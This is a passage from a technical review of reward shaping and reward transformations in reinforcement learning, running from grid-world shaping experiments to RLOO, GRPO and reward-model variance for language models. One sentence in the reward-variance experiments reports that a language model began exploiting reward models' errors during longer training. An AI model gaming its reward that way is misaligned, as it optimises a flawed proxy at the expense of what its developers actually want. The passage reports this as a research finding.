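For example, let γ = 0.9. In state C, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives no immediate reward and leads to D, then E, then a final reward of 10, which arrives two steps later than the reward of 1 would have. The second action is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so it is much better.

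A planner that looks one step ahead compares rewards of 1 and 0 and takes the first action. Looking two steps ahead doesn't help, because the reward of 10 comes on the third step. Suppose Φ is set to the optimal values, which are 8.1 for C, 9 for D and 10 for E. The shaped reward is then 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 for the first action and 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 for the second, so the one-step planner correctly takes the second.

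The potential doesn't have to be exact, since any value above 1.11 for D would make the one-step planner choose the second action. But if that action led to no reward and Φ(D) were 5, the planner would still choose it over the reward of 1. A complete search would reject it, because the shaped reward still ranks whole policies correctly.

Deeper search makes errors in the potential Φ less important, because a search of d steps multiplies them by γᵈ. Suppose Φ is wrong by at most e in any state, the planner's model is correct, and the planner searches again after every step. The planner's policy then loses at most 2γᵈe/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal one. With γ = 0.9 and e = 1, this bound is 18 for one step of search and about 7 for ten steps.

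*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) distinguishes the reward that the designer cares about from the one that the agent plans with. It shows that an agent with this kind of limitation can earn more of the designer's reward if it plans with a different one.

*Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011) compares changing the reward with adding a leaf evaluation. For many planners, every leaf evaluation has a reward function that produces the same behaviour, but some reward functions have no matching leaf evaluation. This is because a reward can distinguish between two routes to the same state, while a leaf evaluation depends only on where the route ends. In the paper's experiments, this extra freedom improved performance when the planner made other approximations besides stopping early.

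If a planner has a correct model and searches every plan of length d, an order-preserving transformation can change its choice of plan only by acting as a leaf evaluation, which scores the state where each plan ends. Shaping does this. Positive scaling doesn't change which plan is best, and S'-redistribution has no effect because the planner averages over next states. A designer who wants to change the planner's choice in any other way has to use a reward that ranks policies differently.

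A learner can also shorten its look-ahead by using a lower discount factor. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) does this with a heuristic h(s), an estimate of each state's value. It trains the agent with the reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and the discount factor λγ, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 this is the original task, and with λ = 0 only the next step counts. The method is equivalent to shaping with h at the original discount factor and then learning with the lower one, up to a constant that depends on the starting state.

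In the example above, λ = 1/3 gives a discount factor of 0.3. Without a heuristic, the second action is worth only 0.3² × 10 = 0.9, so the agent takes the reward of 1. If the heuristic h equals the optimal values, the second action is worth 8.1 again. With a less accurate heuristic, a low λ makes learning easier but can change which policy is best, so Cheng and colleagues increase λ during training.

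They also identify a useful property for a heuristic h. In every state s, at least one action should satisfy E[r + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s), meaning that the expected reward plus the discounted heuristic value of the next state is at least h(s). The state values of any existing policy are a convenient choice because they have this property, but they are usually below the optimal values. R-max needs a potential that is nowhere below the optimal values. Only the optimal value function meets both conditions, so a potential chosen for one learner will usually violate the other's condition.

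## What have experiments with exact potential shaping found?

Exact potential shaping has sped up learning in some experiments and slowed it down in others, depending on the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar made the fullest comparison. They ran 160 training runs on the lava grid from the earlier example and a version with a wall instead of lava, giving the agent either a 7×7 or a 5×5 view. They did ten runs for each combination of reward, task and view, and changed only the reward within each task and view.

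Two of the rewards use exact shaping. The straight-line potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the shortest-path potential is minus the number of cells on the shortest route around walls and lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar divide each distance by its value at the start, so both potentials begin at −1. Near the barrier, the straight-line potential can draw the agent towards wall or lava, while the shortest-path potential leads it through the gap.

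Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their main comparisons before the runs. Those comparisons use the average success rate over all of training (the area under the success curve), so they don't separate learning speed from the final success rate. The table shows this average for each reward.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line | Shortest-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
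| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential raised average success by 0.27 with the 7×7 view (p = 0.0499, corrected for multiple comparisons) and by 0.35 with the 5×5 view (p = 0.007). The first result is borderline, but the second supports it. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference in the lava task, but it lowered average success by 0.12 in the wall task with the 5×5 view (p = 0.002). The paper doesn't emphasize this last result, but it is confirmatory evidence that exact shaping can slow learning.

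The other registered comparisons with the plain reward showed no reliable difference. The drop from 0.94 to 0.65 in the last row is also not reliable, and it comes mostly from three runs that never learned.

Exploratory measurements suggest that the shortest-path potential helped by leading agents to the gap in the lava. Without shaping, most failures in the lava task after the first 100,000 steps were timeouts, and in 88% of the timeouts the agent had not crossed the lava line. It had learned to avoid the lava but not to find the gap. With the 7×7 view, 23% of final episodes still ended this way under the straight-line potential, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential. The wall task with the 7×7 view had almost no room for improvement.

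Khabibullaev and Dandekar didn't test whether giving the shortest-path distance directly to the critic would help as much as shaping does. A separate registered test found no evidence that the benefit of shaping depends on the size of the view, but its intervals were wide.

### Early deaths

Both potentials increased early deaths in lava. These are the death rates over the first 500,000 training steps, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar class as exploratory:

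| View | No shaping | Straight-line | Shortest-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5×5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

The proposed cause, the immediate extra reward for stepping into lava, also applies to the shortest-path potential. When the agent is six cells from the goal on a path that was 12 cells long at the start, a step into lava adds 0.5 to the reward, while the best step towards the goal adds about 0.09.

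Another experiment lowered the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to the lava. This reduces the reward for entering those cells from cells farther from the lava, but it also adds 0.118 to the reward for stepping from them into the lava. The gap in the line of lava is itself next to lava, so the change can also make the only safe route less attractive. Early deaths stayed high, at 56.3% with the 7×7 view, and average success didn't change detectably.

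### Rewards for standing still

Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward for an ordinary step into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part measures progress. The second is positive whenever the potential is negative, even if the agent only turns on the spot. With γ = 0.99, the second part is 0.01 per step at the start, where Φ = −1.

An agent that stays at the start for all 324 steps therefore collects 3.24 in shaping rewards before discounting, while a successful 20-step episode collects about 1.1. With discounting, the totals are 0.96 for staying at the start and 1 for the successful episode.

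This per-step term looked like a possible explanation for the three shortest-path runs that never learned the wall task with the 5×5 view. Almost all their training episodes timed out. Before discounting, these agents earned 2.51 to 2.77 in an episode that timed out and only 2.11 to 2.14 in one that reached the goal.

To test the explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except at terminal states. Standing still then gave zero reward at the start and a slightly negative reward closer to the goal. Even so, 2 of 10 runs never learned, and average success was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the unshifted potential. They conclude that the per-step term alone doesn't explain the failures.

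However, the shift also lowers the reward for the last step by 1. If the agent reaches the goal in 20 steps, the shaped reward for that step falls from about 1.03 to 0.03. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten shifted runs had a training success rate below 5%, compared with three of the unshifted runs. The two additional failures may therefore have had a different cause from the original three.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also suggest reward normalisation as a possible cause, but they didn't test it. They chose the shifted potential after seeing the first results, so this experiment is exploratory.

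### The same distances without deductions

For contrast, Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with a bonus that rewards progress but never deducts anything for moving away:

max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)).

Here Φ is the straight-line potential. A round trip between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118. Repeating it forever has a discounted value of about 2.0, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

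None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task. In the registered comparisons, average success was lower than with exact straight-line shaping by 0.90 in the wall task (p < 0.001) and 0.45 in the lava task (p = 0.019). The agents looped in nearly every evaluation episode. They also had the lowest early death rate in the lava task, 7.7%, presumably because looping kept them away from the lava.

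This bonus can change which policy is best, so unlike the failures under exact shaping, these might persist even with perfect optimisation.

### Slower learning or a different final policy?

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested each agent on 100 new maps after 3 million steps. The table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, the number of runs that never learned.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line | Shortest-path |
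|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.76 (1) | 0.61 (3) | 0.93 (0) |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.71 (2) | 0.71 (1) | 0.89 (0) |
| Wall, 7×7 | 1.00 (0) | 0.97 (0) | 0.98 (0) |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.96 (0) | 0.93 (0) | 0.68 (3) |

In the wall task, the straight-line potential's slowdown was confirmed, but final success differed only slightly (0.93 against 0.96). In the lava task with the 5×5 view, the potential led to early deaths but no loss of final success.

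The shortest-path potential's advantage in the lava task persisted to the end of training. Longer runs might have closed this gap, but training used no entropy bonus, so a nearly deterministic policy would rarely have tried anything new, and some of the stuck runs might have stayed stuck. The registered tests covered average success during training, not these final success rates.

The final policy also depends on how the agent chooses actions after training. In five runs without shaping on the lava task with the 7×7 view, agents that sampled actions from their policy died in 1.8% of episodes and timed out in 22%. When they always took the most probable action, they never died but timed out in 38% of episodes.

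All these results come from two small tasks, with normalised rewards and one set of PPO settings used for every reward. Tuning the learning rate separately for each reward could make the differences larger or smaller.

### Matching the potential to the starting values

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's shift is one case of a method from *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 paper in which Müller and Kudenko work out which constant to add to a potential. They consider the first time a Q-learner tries an action. If every action value starts at Q₀ and the shaped reward is R′, the target is R′ + γQ₀. The action's value therefore rises exactly when

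R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀.

For the potential to guide the agent, the shaped reward should be above this threshold when a step raises the potential and below it when a step lowers the potential.

Suppose that every ordinary step has the same plain reward r. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to the reward for each ordinary step. If the designer chooses

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

an action's value rises exactly when γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is positive, where Φ is the original potential. The starting values and the step reward no longer matter.

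Müller and Kudenko use the threshold (1 − γ)Q₀ at the last step of an episode too. The threshold there should be Q₀, because a learner doesn't bootstrap from a terminal state and its target is R′ alone. The two thresholds are equal when Q₀ = 0.

Even with the right b, small changes in potential can produce a shaping reward with the wrong sign. With γ = 0.95, moving from a potential of 0.90 to 0.94 gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.94 − 0.90 = −0.007, although the agent has made progress. To reduce this problem, Müller and Kudenko made their potentials grow exponentially towards the goal.

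They tested the formula with Q-learning on a grid, using starting values of −1, 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward only at the goal. The matching values of the shift b are −0.05, 0 and 0.05. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, averaged over five runs. The difference is in learning speed, since tabular Q-learning would eventually find the optimal policy with the other shifts too, given enough exploration.

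They then trained DQN on two standard control tasks, with ten runs for each shift. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 per step for balancing a pole, and the potential is higher when the pole is closer to vertical. The formula gives a shift of b ≈ −1. DQN learned faster with shifts of zero or below than it did without shaping, while positive shifts left its performance close to zero. The size of a negative shift made little difference, so the result supports the predicted direction of the shift but not the exact formula.

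Positive shifts could also fail in Cart Pole because of how episodes end. With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the potential falls by 100 in every non-terminal state, so dropping the pole adds 100 to the reward. Balancing is still worth more in the long run, but an untrained network's value estimates don't yet reflect that.

In Mountain Car, where each step has a reward of −1 and the potential increases with the car's speed, the formula gives b ≈ 1. That shift worked best, and the only other shift with which the agent reliably solved the task was 0. A shift of 1 also adds 100 to the reward for reaching the goal, which encourages the right behaviour in this task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting values from that of the larger final reward.

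### Shaping with the agent's own value estimates

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk and colleagues use the potential Φ(s) = ηV(s), where V is the agent's current value estimate and η sets the strength of the shaping. They trained DQN on 40 Atari games with six positive values of η, running each setting five times per game. With the best η for each game, the score rose by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six.

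Adamczyk and colleagues picked the best of six η settings after seeing the results, which can produce apparent gains by chance. The six losses are harder to attribute to chance, because in those games every setting did worse than no shaping.

The shaping reward has the exact form at each update. Substituting ηV for the potential in the Q-learning error gives

r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) − (η/(1 + η))(V(s) − Q(s, a))],

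provided that the same network supplies all the values. With η = 2, this is a learner with three times the step size and a third of the reward. It also lowers each action's target by two thirds of the gap between that action's value and the best one. That last change is advantage learning, the gap-widening rule with which Bellemare and colleagues improved DQN's scores in most Atari games.

The improvement may therefore come from wider action gaps or a better step size, and it provides little evidence about shaping with a fixed potential. The convergence proof also requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99, but the Atari experiments used values from 0.5 to 10.

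### Potentials from language and vision models

Several studies from 2026 use language or vision models to design extra rewards, but not all of these rewards have the exact potential form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the reward as code. They state that this reward is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, so their results do not test exact shaping. On a small lava task, the model's first attempt lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. But on a harder task with a key and a door, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 97.6% after the model had revised its reward using training results.

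*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* uses a language model's score of the agent's progress towards its current subgoal g as the potential Φ(s, g). The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), with the same subgoal in both terms. If the subgoal changes from g to g′ when the agent reaches s′, the next shaping reward subtracts Φ(s′, g′) instead of Φ(s′, g), so the terms no longer cancel. For example, if the score is 1 for the finished subgoal and 0.1 for the new one, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.9γ, so the ranking of policies can change.

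The potential is also nonzero at the end of an episode. In the paper's three-state check, a constant potential of 1 would lower the optimal return from 0.9 to −0.1 if the terminal potential were zero, but the paper reports 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is the terminal state's potential, discounted over two steps. The paper's only training experiment ran without shaping, because scoring every step would have taken weeks, so it provides no evidence about how shaped agents learn.

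*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses exact potential shaping. A vision-language model compares two images of a robot's workspace and judges which is closer to the goal. A second network learns a potential from these judgements, and the potential is set to zero at terminal states. After each update to the potential, the code recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored transitions.

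They trained SAC on seven simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method. On five of the tasks, 55% to 75% of the model's judgements were correct, and shaping clearly sped up learning compared with the plain reward. On the other two, the judgements were no better than chance and shaping helped only slightly. With the plain reward, many runs never reached the goal and so earned no reward. The gains therefore came partly from more runs finding the goal within the training budget.

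When Müller and Kudenko added the learned scores directly to the reward instead of using them as a potential, results were similar to those from shaping on two of the five tasks, but the scores interfered with learning on the other three. This agrees with the grid experiments, where the same distance information was far more harmful as a plain bonus than as a potential.

To test how much accuracy matters, they replaced the vision-language model with artificial judgements of known accuracy in a door-opening task, with 20 runs per accuracy level. More accurate judgements led to faster learning. When most judgements were wrong, agents tended to do worse at first than with the plain reward but eventually did better, even when every judgement was wrong.

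Guidance towards the goal can't explain that last result, because a potential learned from entirely wrong judgements points away from the goal. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping may have made exploration more efficient. A positive potential does act like optimistic starting values. But the shaped agents stored their latest 200,000 transitions, while the agents with the plain reward stored up to a million, so some of the improvement could come from this difference instead of the reward.

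## Do the equivalences hold for policy gradients and language models?

Adding the same number to every reward leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged but changes the updates from individual samples, which can lead the learner to a different final policy.

In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the learner samples an action a from its policy π, receives a reward r, and adds ηr∇log π(a) to its parameters, where η is the step size. Adding c to every reward changes the average update by ηc times

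Σ π(a)∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The sum is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1.

This example uses individual samples and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. A softmax policy gives each action a number called a logit and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(logit). Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 1/2. With a step size of 1, sampling an action with reward r raises its logit by r/2 and lowers the other by r/2. The table shows the probability of the worse action after one update.

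| Added to every reward | Learner sampled the better action | Learner sampled the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The better action's logit rises by 0.25 on average in all three rows, but the individual updates differ greatly. With 1 added, both rewards are positive, so each update makes the sampled action more likely. The learner then samples that action more often, which raises its probability further. In 30% of runs, the first three samples are all the worse action, and its probability rises to 0.87. With the plain reward, the same three samples occur in 12.5% of runs and leave its probability at 0.5.

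Potential shaping can have the same effect in longer tasks, because it lowers every complete return from a state s by Φ(s). A learner that trains on complete returns makes the same updates as one that gets the plain reward and subtracts Φ(s) from each return. Researchers call the subtracted number a baseline, and lowering it by 1 is the same as adding 1 to every return.

### Baselines can decide where learning ends

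Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call a learner committal in *Beyond variance reduction* if it quickly settles on the actions it has already taken, regardless of their quality. Low baselines cause this by making most updates positive. When the baseline is high, most updates are negative, so the learner becomes less likely to repeat the action it just took and keeps exploring.

Chung and colleagues' main results concern the natural policy gradient, which adds η(r − b)/π(a) to the logit of the sampled action, where b is the baseline. Unlike ordinary policy-gradient steps, these steps don't shrink as the probability of an action approaches 1. They prove that with two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, a fixed step size and any fixed baseline below 0, the learner may choose the worse action forever. When 1 is added to both rewards in the example above, a natural-gradient learner never tries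 the better action in about 41% of runs.

They also ran this problem with a baseline of −1, using three step sizes and 100 runs of 200 steps for each. The learner settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

A learner using the ordinary policy gradient provably converges in probability to the better action, but this can take a long time. In the example with 1 added, about 5% of these learners still haven't tried the better action after 100 updates.

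Baselines are usually said to help by reducing the variance of the updates, but they can also affect which action the policy settles on. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines with the same variance, one 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline and one 0.5 below it, on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some of the 15 with the lower baseline settled on the action worth 0.7.

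They also prove that in this problem even the baseline with the least variance can lead to the wrong action, while a baseline with more variance leads to the right one with probability 1. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes the best action more likely at every update, whichever action the learner samples. A baseline below 0.7 makes the second-best action more likely each time the learner samples it.

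A learner can also avoid getting stuck by sampling from a separate policy that keeps trying every action. Importance sampling reweights the samples to correct for the difference between the two policies. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, if the smallest sampling probability falls more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of updates.

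These proofs cover problems with a single decision. Chung and colleagues tested a longer task in a 10×10 grid with four rooms, where the best goal was in the room farthest from the start. They gave the natural policy gradient exact action values, so any differences came from the baseline and the sampling. With a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, agents got stuck on policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to higher returns, though the policies stayed too random to reach the best possible return.

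*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that, with the true value of the current state as the baseline, the natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 in single-decision tasks with bounded rewards. Its expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If the rewards are noisy, the proof also requires a step size that depends on the true average rewards. The result extends to longer tasks with finitely many states if the agent can start in any state and knows the exact action values.

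The proof depends on how quickly the learner commits to one action. Suppose it samples the same action t times in a row. Without a baseline, the combined probability of all other actions can shrink exponentially in t, so the learner may never sample them again. With the true state value as the baseline, r − V(s) approaches zero as the policy becomes certain, so the combined probability of the other actions shrinks no faster than 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, which guarantees that the learner eventually tries another action. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so Mei and colleagues conclude that it can't explain the difference.

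A learner can take a long time to reach the best action. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the learner started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action, which was worth 0.95, while the best was worth 0.97. It took about 8 million updates to leave the second-best action.

In these one-step problems, adding a constant c to every reward makes no difference if the baseline is exact, because the true state value also shifts by c and r − V(s) stays the same. If a learned critic starts near zero, the shift does change r − V(s) until the critic has learned the constant, as with the −Φ term in the actor-critic case.

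### Which changes preserve the ranking for a language model?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on rewards for complete responses. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that treating the whole response as a single action may be more appropriate, because the reward arrives only at the end. Each prompt then starts a one-step episode in which the prompt x is the state and the response y is the action. The expected return is the average reward r(x, y) over prompts and responses.

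In this setting, the characterisation theorem of Skalse and Abate allows two kinds of change:

- The designer can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt. This is potential shaping, with zero potential after the response. Every policy's expected return changes by the average constant.
- The designer can multiply all rewards by one positive number, which must be the same for every prompt.

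S'-redistribution adds nothing here, because a response always leads to the same ending.

Reward models often differ by the first kind of change. Their training usually assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, so the data can't determine that constant.

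Multiplying the reward by a different positive constant for each prompt can change the ranking of policies, because it changes how much each prompt counts in the average reward. It doesn't change which response is best for any prompt, so it preserves the optimal policies if the model can learn the best response to every prompt.

An increasing re-mapping of the scores can also change the ranking, because it can move policies that act at random above or below others, as in the earlier example with policies X, Y and Z. Suppose three responses to a prompt score 0, 0.6 and 1. Always giving the middle response earns 0.6, which beats the average of 0.5 from choosing between the other two with equal probability. Squaring the scores lowers the 0.6 to 0.36 but leaves the 0.5 unchanged, so the order reverses. If there are only two possible scores, any increasing re-mapping, such as replacing 1 and 0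 with 1 and −1, is a shift combined with a positive scaling, so it preserves the ranking when applied to all prompts.

### How RLOO and GRPO treat these changes

Two common methods sample a group of responses to each prompt and compare their rewards. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other responses in the group. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both methods use the result in place of r in the update.

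| Change to the rewards | Ranking of policies | RLOO updates | GRPO updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | Same | Same | Same |
| One common scale c | Same | c times as large | Same |
| A different scale for each prompt | Can change | Scaled separately for each prompt | Same |
| Increasing re-mapping of three or more scores | Can change | Change | Change |

(GRPO implementations usually add a small number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so its updates are only nearly the same after rescaling.)

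Both methods therefore remove the effect of constant shifts exactly. If the learner in the two-action example samples the worse response twice, the two rewards are equal, so neither method makes an update, whether the reward is −1, 0 or 1, and the constant can no longer push the learner towards that response.

A baseline shared between prompts is less reliable. *Back to Basics* describes using the running average of all rewards during training as the baseline. Suppose coding and poetry prompts are equally common, and a reward model scores every response to coding prompts near 5 and every response to poetry prompts near −5. The running average is then about 0, so the learner makes almost every sampled coding response more likely and almost every sampled poem less likely. These changes cancel on average, but not in any single update.

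A common scale acts on RLOO like a change in the learning rate, as it does on other policy-gradient methods.

Re-mapping the scores can even reverse an update. For the three responses above, RLOO gives the middle one an advantage of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, which makes it more likely. If the scores are squared, the advantage becomes 0.36 − 0.5 = −0.14, which makes it less likely. The sign also changes under GRPO.

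Under GRPO, two rewards can rank policies differently and still produce identical training runs (third row), because GRPO removes the scale of each prompt's rewards.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards because it gives more weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. If a response earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct responses. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one response in the group is correct, the division enlarges updates by a factor of about 3 for groups of 8 and up to about 10 for groups of 64 to 128. When half of the responses are correct, the factor is 2 regardless of group size.

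The division also changes what the model is trained to maximise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyse several methods for rewards of 1 and 0, where p is now the model's probability of answering a question correctly. REINFORCE maximises the average of p over questions. Rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its own correct responses, maximises the average of log p, or something close to it. For large groups, GRPO approximately maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, because the derivative of this function, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is the extra weight from the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) adds that this description leaves out the clipping of updates, and derives an exact version for finite groups.

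These objectives all rank policies the same way when there is only one question, because each one increases with p, but they can rank policies differently when there are two. Suppose policy A answers the first question correctly 65% of the time and the second 90% of the time, while policy B answers them correctly 50% and 100% of the time.

| Method and objective | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
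| REINFORCE: average p | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| Rejection sampling: average log p | −0.27 | −0.35 |
| GRPO: average 2 arcsin √p | 2.19 | 2.36 |

Only GRPO's objective prefers B, because it gives more weight to improvements near 0% and 100%. Davis and Recht point out that if the model is expressive enough and training finds the global maximum, the choice of objective doesn't matter, since the best policy answers every question correctly. If the model can't answer everything, or stops training early, the objective may affect how its accuracy is balanced across questions. Davis and Recht say the practical effect is hard to guess, and see no reason to prefer any of the objectives to the plain average of p.

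Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its updates differ from RLOO's only by a constant factor. *Reinforcement Learning* shows that RLOO's updates are J/(J − 1) times as large for groups of J responses, or 8/7 times as large for groups of 8.

In experiments on maths problems, Dr. GRPO kept the accuracy of GRPO but produced much shorter incorrect responses. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length, so the experiments don't show the effect of removing the standard deviation alone. Dividing by length reduces the penalty per word for long wrong answers, so the shorter responses fit the removal of that division better.

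Groups in which every response earns the same reward produce no update under any of these methods. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantage estimates from the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. A correct response then has a true advantage of 0.99, but in a group of 8 that contains it, the average reward is at least 0.125, so its estimated advantage is at most 0.875. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change this bias.

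### Accurate reward models can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than an equal ranking of policies, because two reward models that are both 66% accurate may be wrong about different pairs. Even a perfectly accurate model only has to order the responses to each prompt correctly, so its rewards may be any increasing function of the true rewards, with a different function for each prompt.

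Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 1. The model has perfect accuracy because it orders every pair correctly, but the gaps between its scores are not proportional to the gaps between the true rewards. This changes the ranking of policies, as squaring the scores did.

Training with the reward model may also be slow. If the language model currently gives only the two lower-scoring responses, with equal probability, the gradient that should make the better one more likely is 90 times smaller, because their scores differ by 0.01 instead of 0.9.

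Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses the language model currently gives to a prompt. Let v be its average over the training prompts when training begins. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3). If v is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times larger. The same bound applies to raising the expected true reward, however accurate the reward model is.

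The theorem covers language models that choose each word with a softmax, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. A second theorem assumes a table with a separate logit for each response. Under that assumption, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it much faster.

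Razin and colleagues note that multiplying all scores by c, which preserves the ranking of policies, multiplies the variance by c². With c = 0.001, the minimum training time in their analysis becomes 100 times longer. If there is no penalty for leaving the reference model, the actual time becomes 1,000 times longer. A higher learning rate can correct this slowdown, but no single learning rate can correct uneven gaps between scores.

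### The experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues used RLOO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from a public dataset. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five other reward models to imitate it, varying the share of training prompts whose example responses came from Pythia. A sixth reward model ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but with smaller gaps between their scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale and did three training runs with each.

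| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Accurate, with reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the accurate reward model with reduced gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the reward models than under the true reward, and could fall, because the language model began to exploit the reward models' errors.

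Across the reward models, the increase in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so their exact values mean little.

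The experiments don't test pure scaling, because the rewards were put on a common scale meant to remove it. This should also have undone any uniform shrinking of the true reward, so the lower variance of the sixth reward (0.111 against 0.256) suggests that it reduced some gaps more than others, which can change the ranking of policies. The slow training shows that perfect accuracy isn't enough for fast learning, but not that two rewards with the same ranking of policies trained at different speeds.

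Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained. They trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, and the reward model that gave the largest increase in true reward was not the same for every language model. This is possible because reward variance depends on which responses a language model is likely to give.

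Accuracy is sufficient for best-of-N sampling, a common method in which a language model writes N responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing re-mapping of them gives the same result. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

### A near-test of shifted rewards

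Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, come closest to testing a constant shift on language models. They trained some models only on correct responses, with a reward of 1, and others only on incorrect responses, with a reward of −1. Ignoring a response is the same as giving it a reward of 0. The first group therefore had rewards of 1 and 0 for correct and incorrect responses, and the second had 0 and −1. The two rewards differ by exactly 1, so they rank all policies the same way and have the same expected gradient. (Zhu and colleagues don't describe their experiment as a test of shifted rewards.)

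The models nevertheless behaved differently. After training on 7,500 maths problems with either only positive or only negative rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems on the first attempt. With only positive rewards, its responses quickly became less varied, and when it had more than 8 attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. With only negative rewards, its responses stayed about as varied as before, and it solved at least about as many problems as before training, even with 256 attempts per problem.

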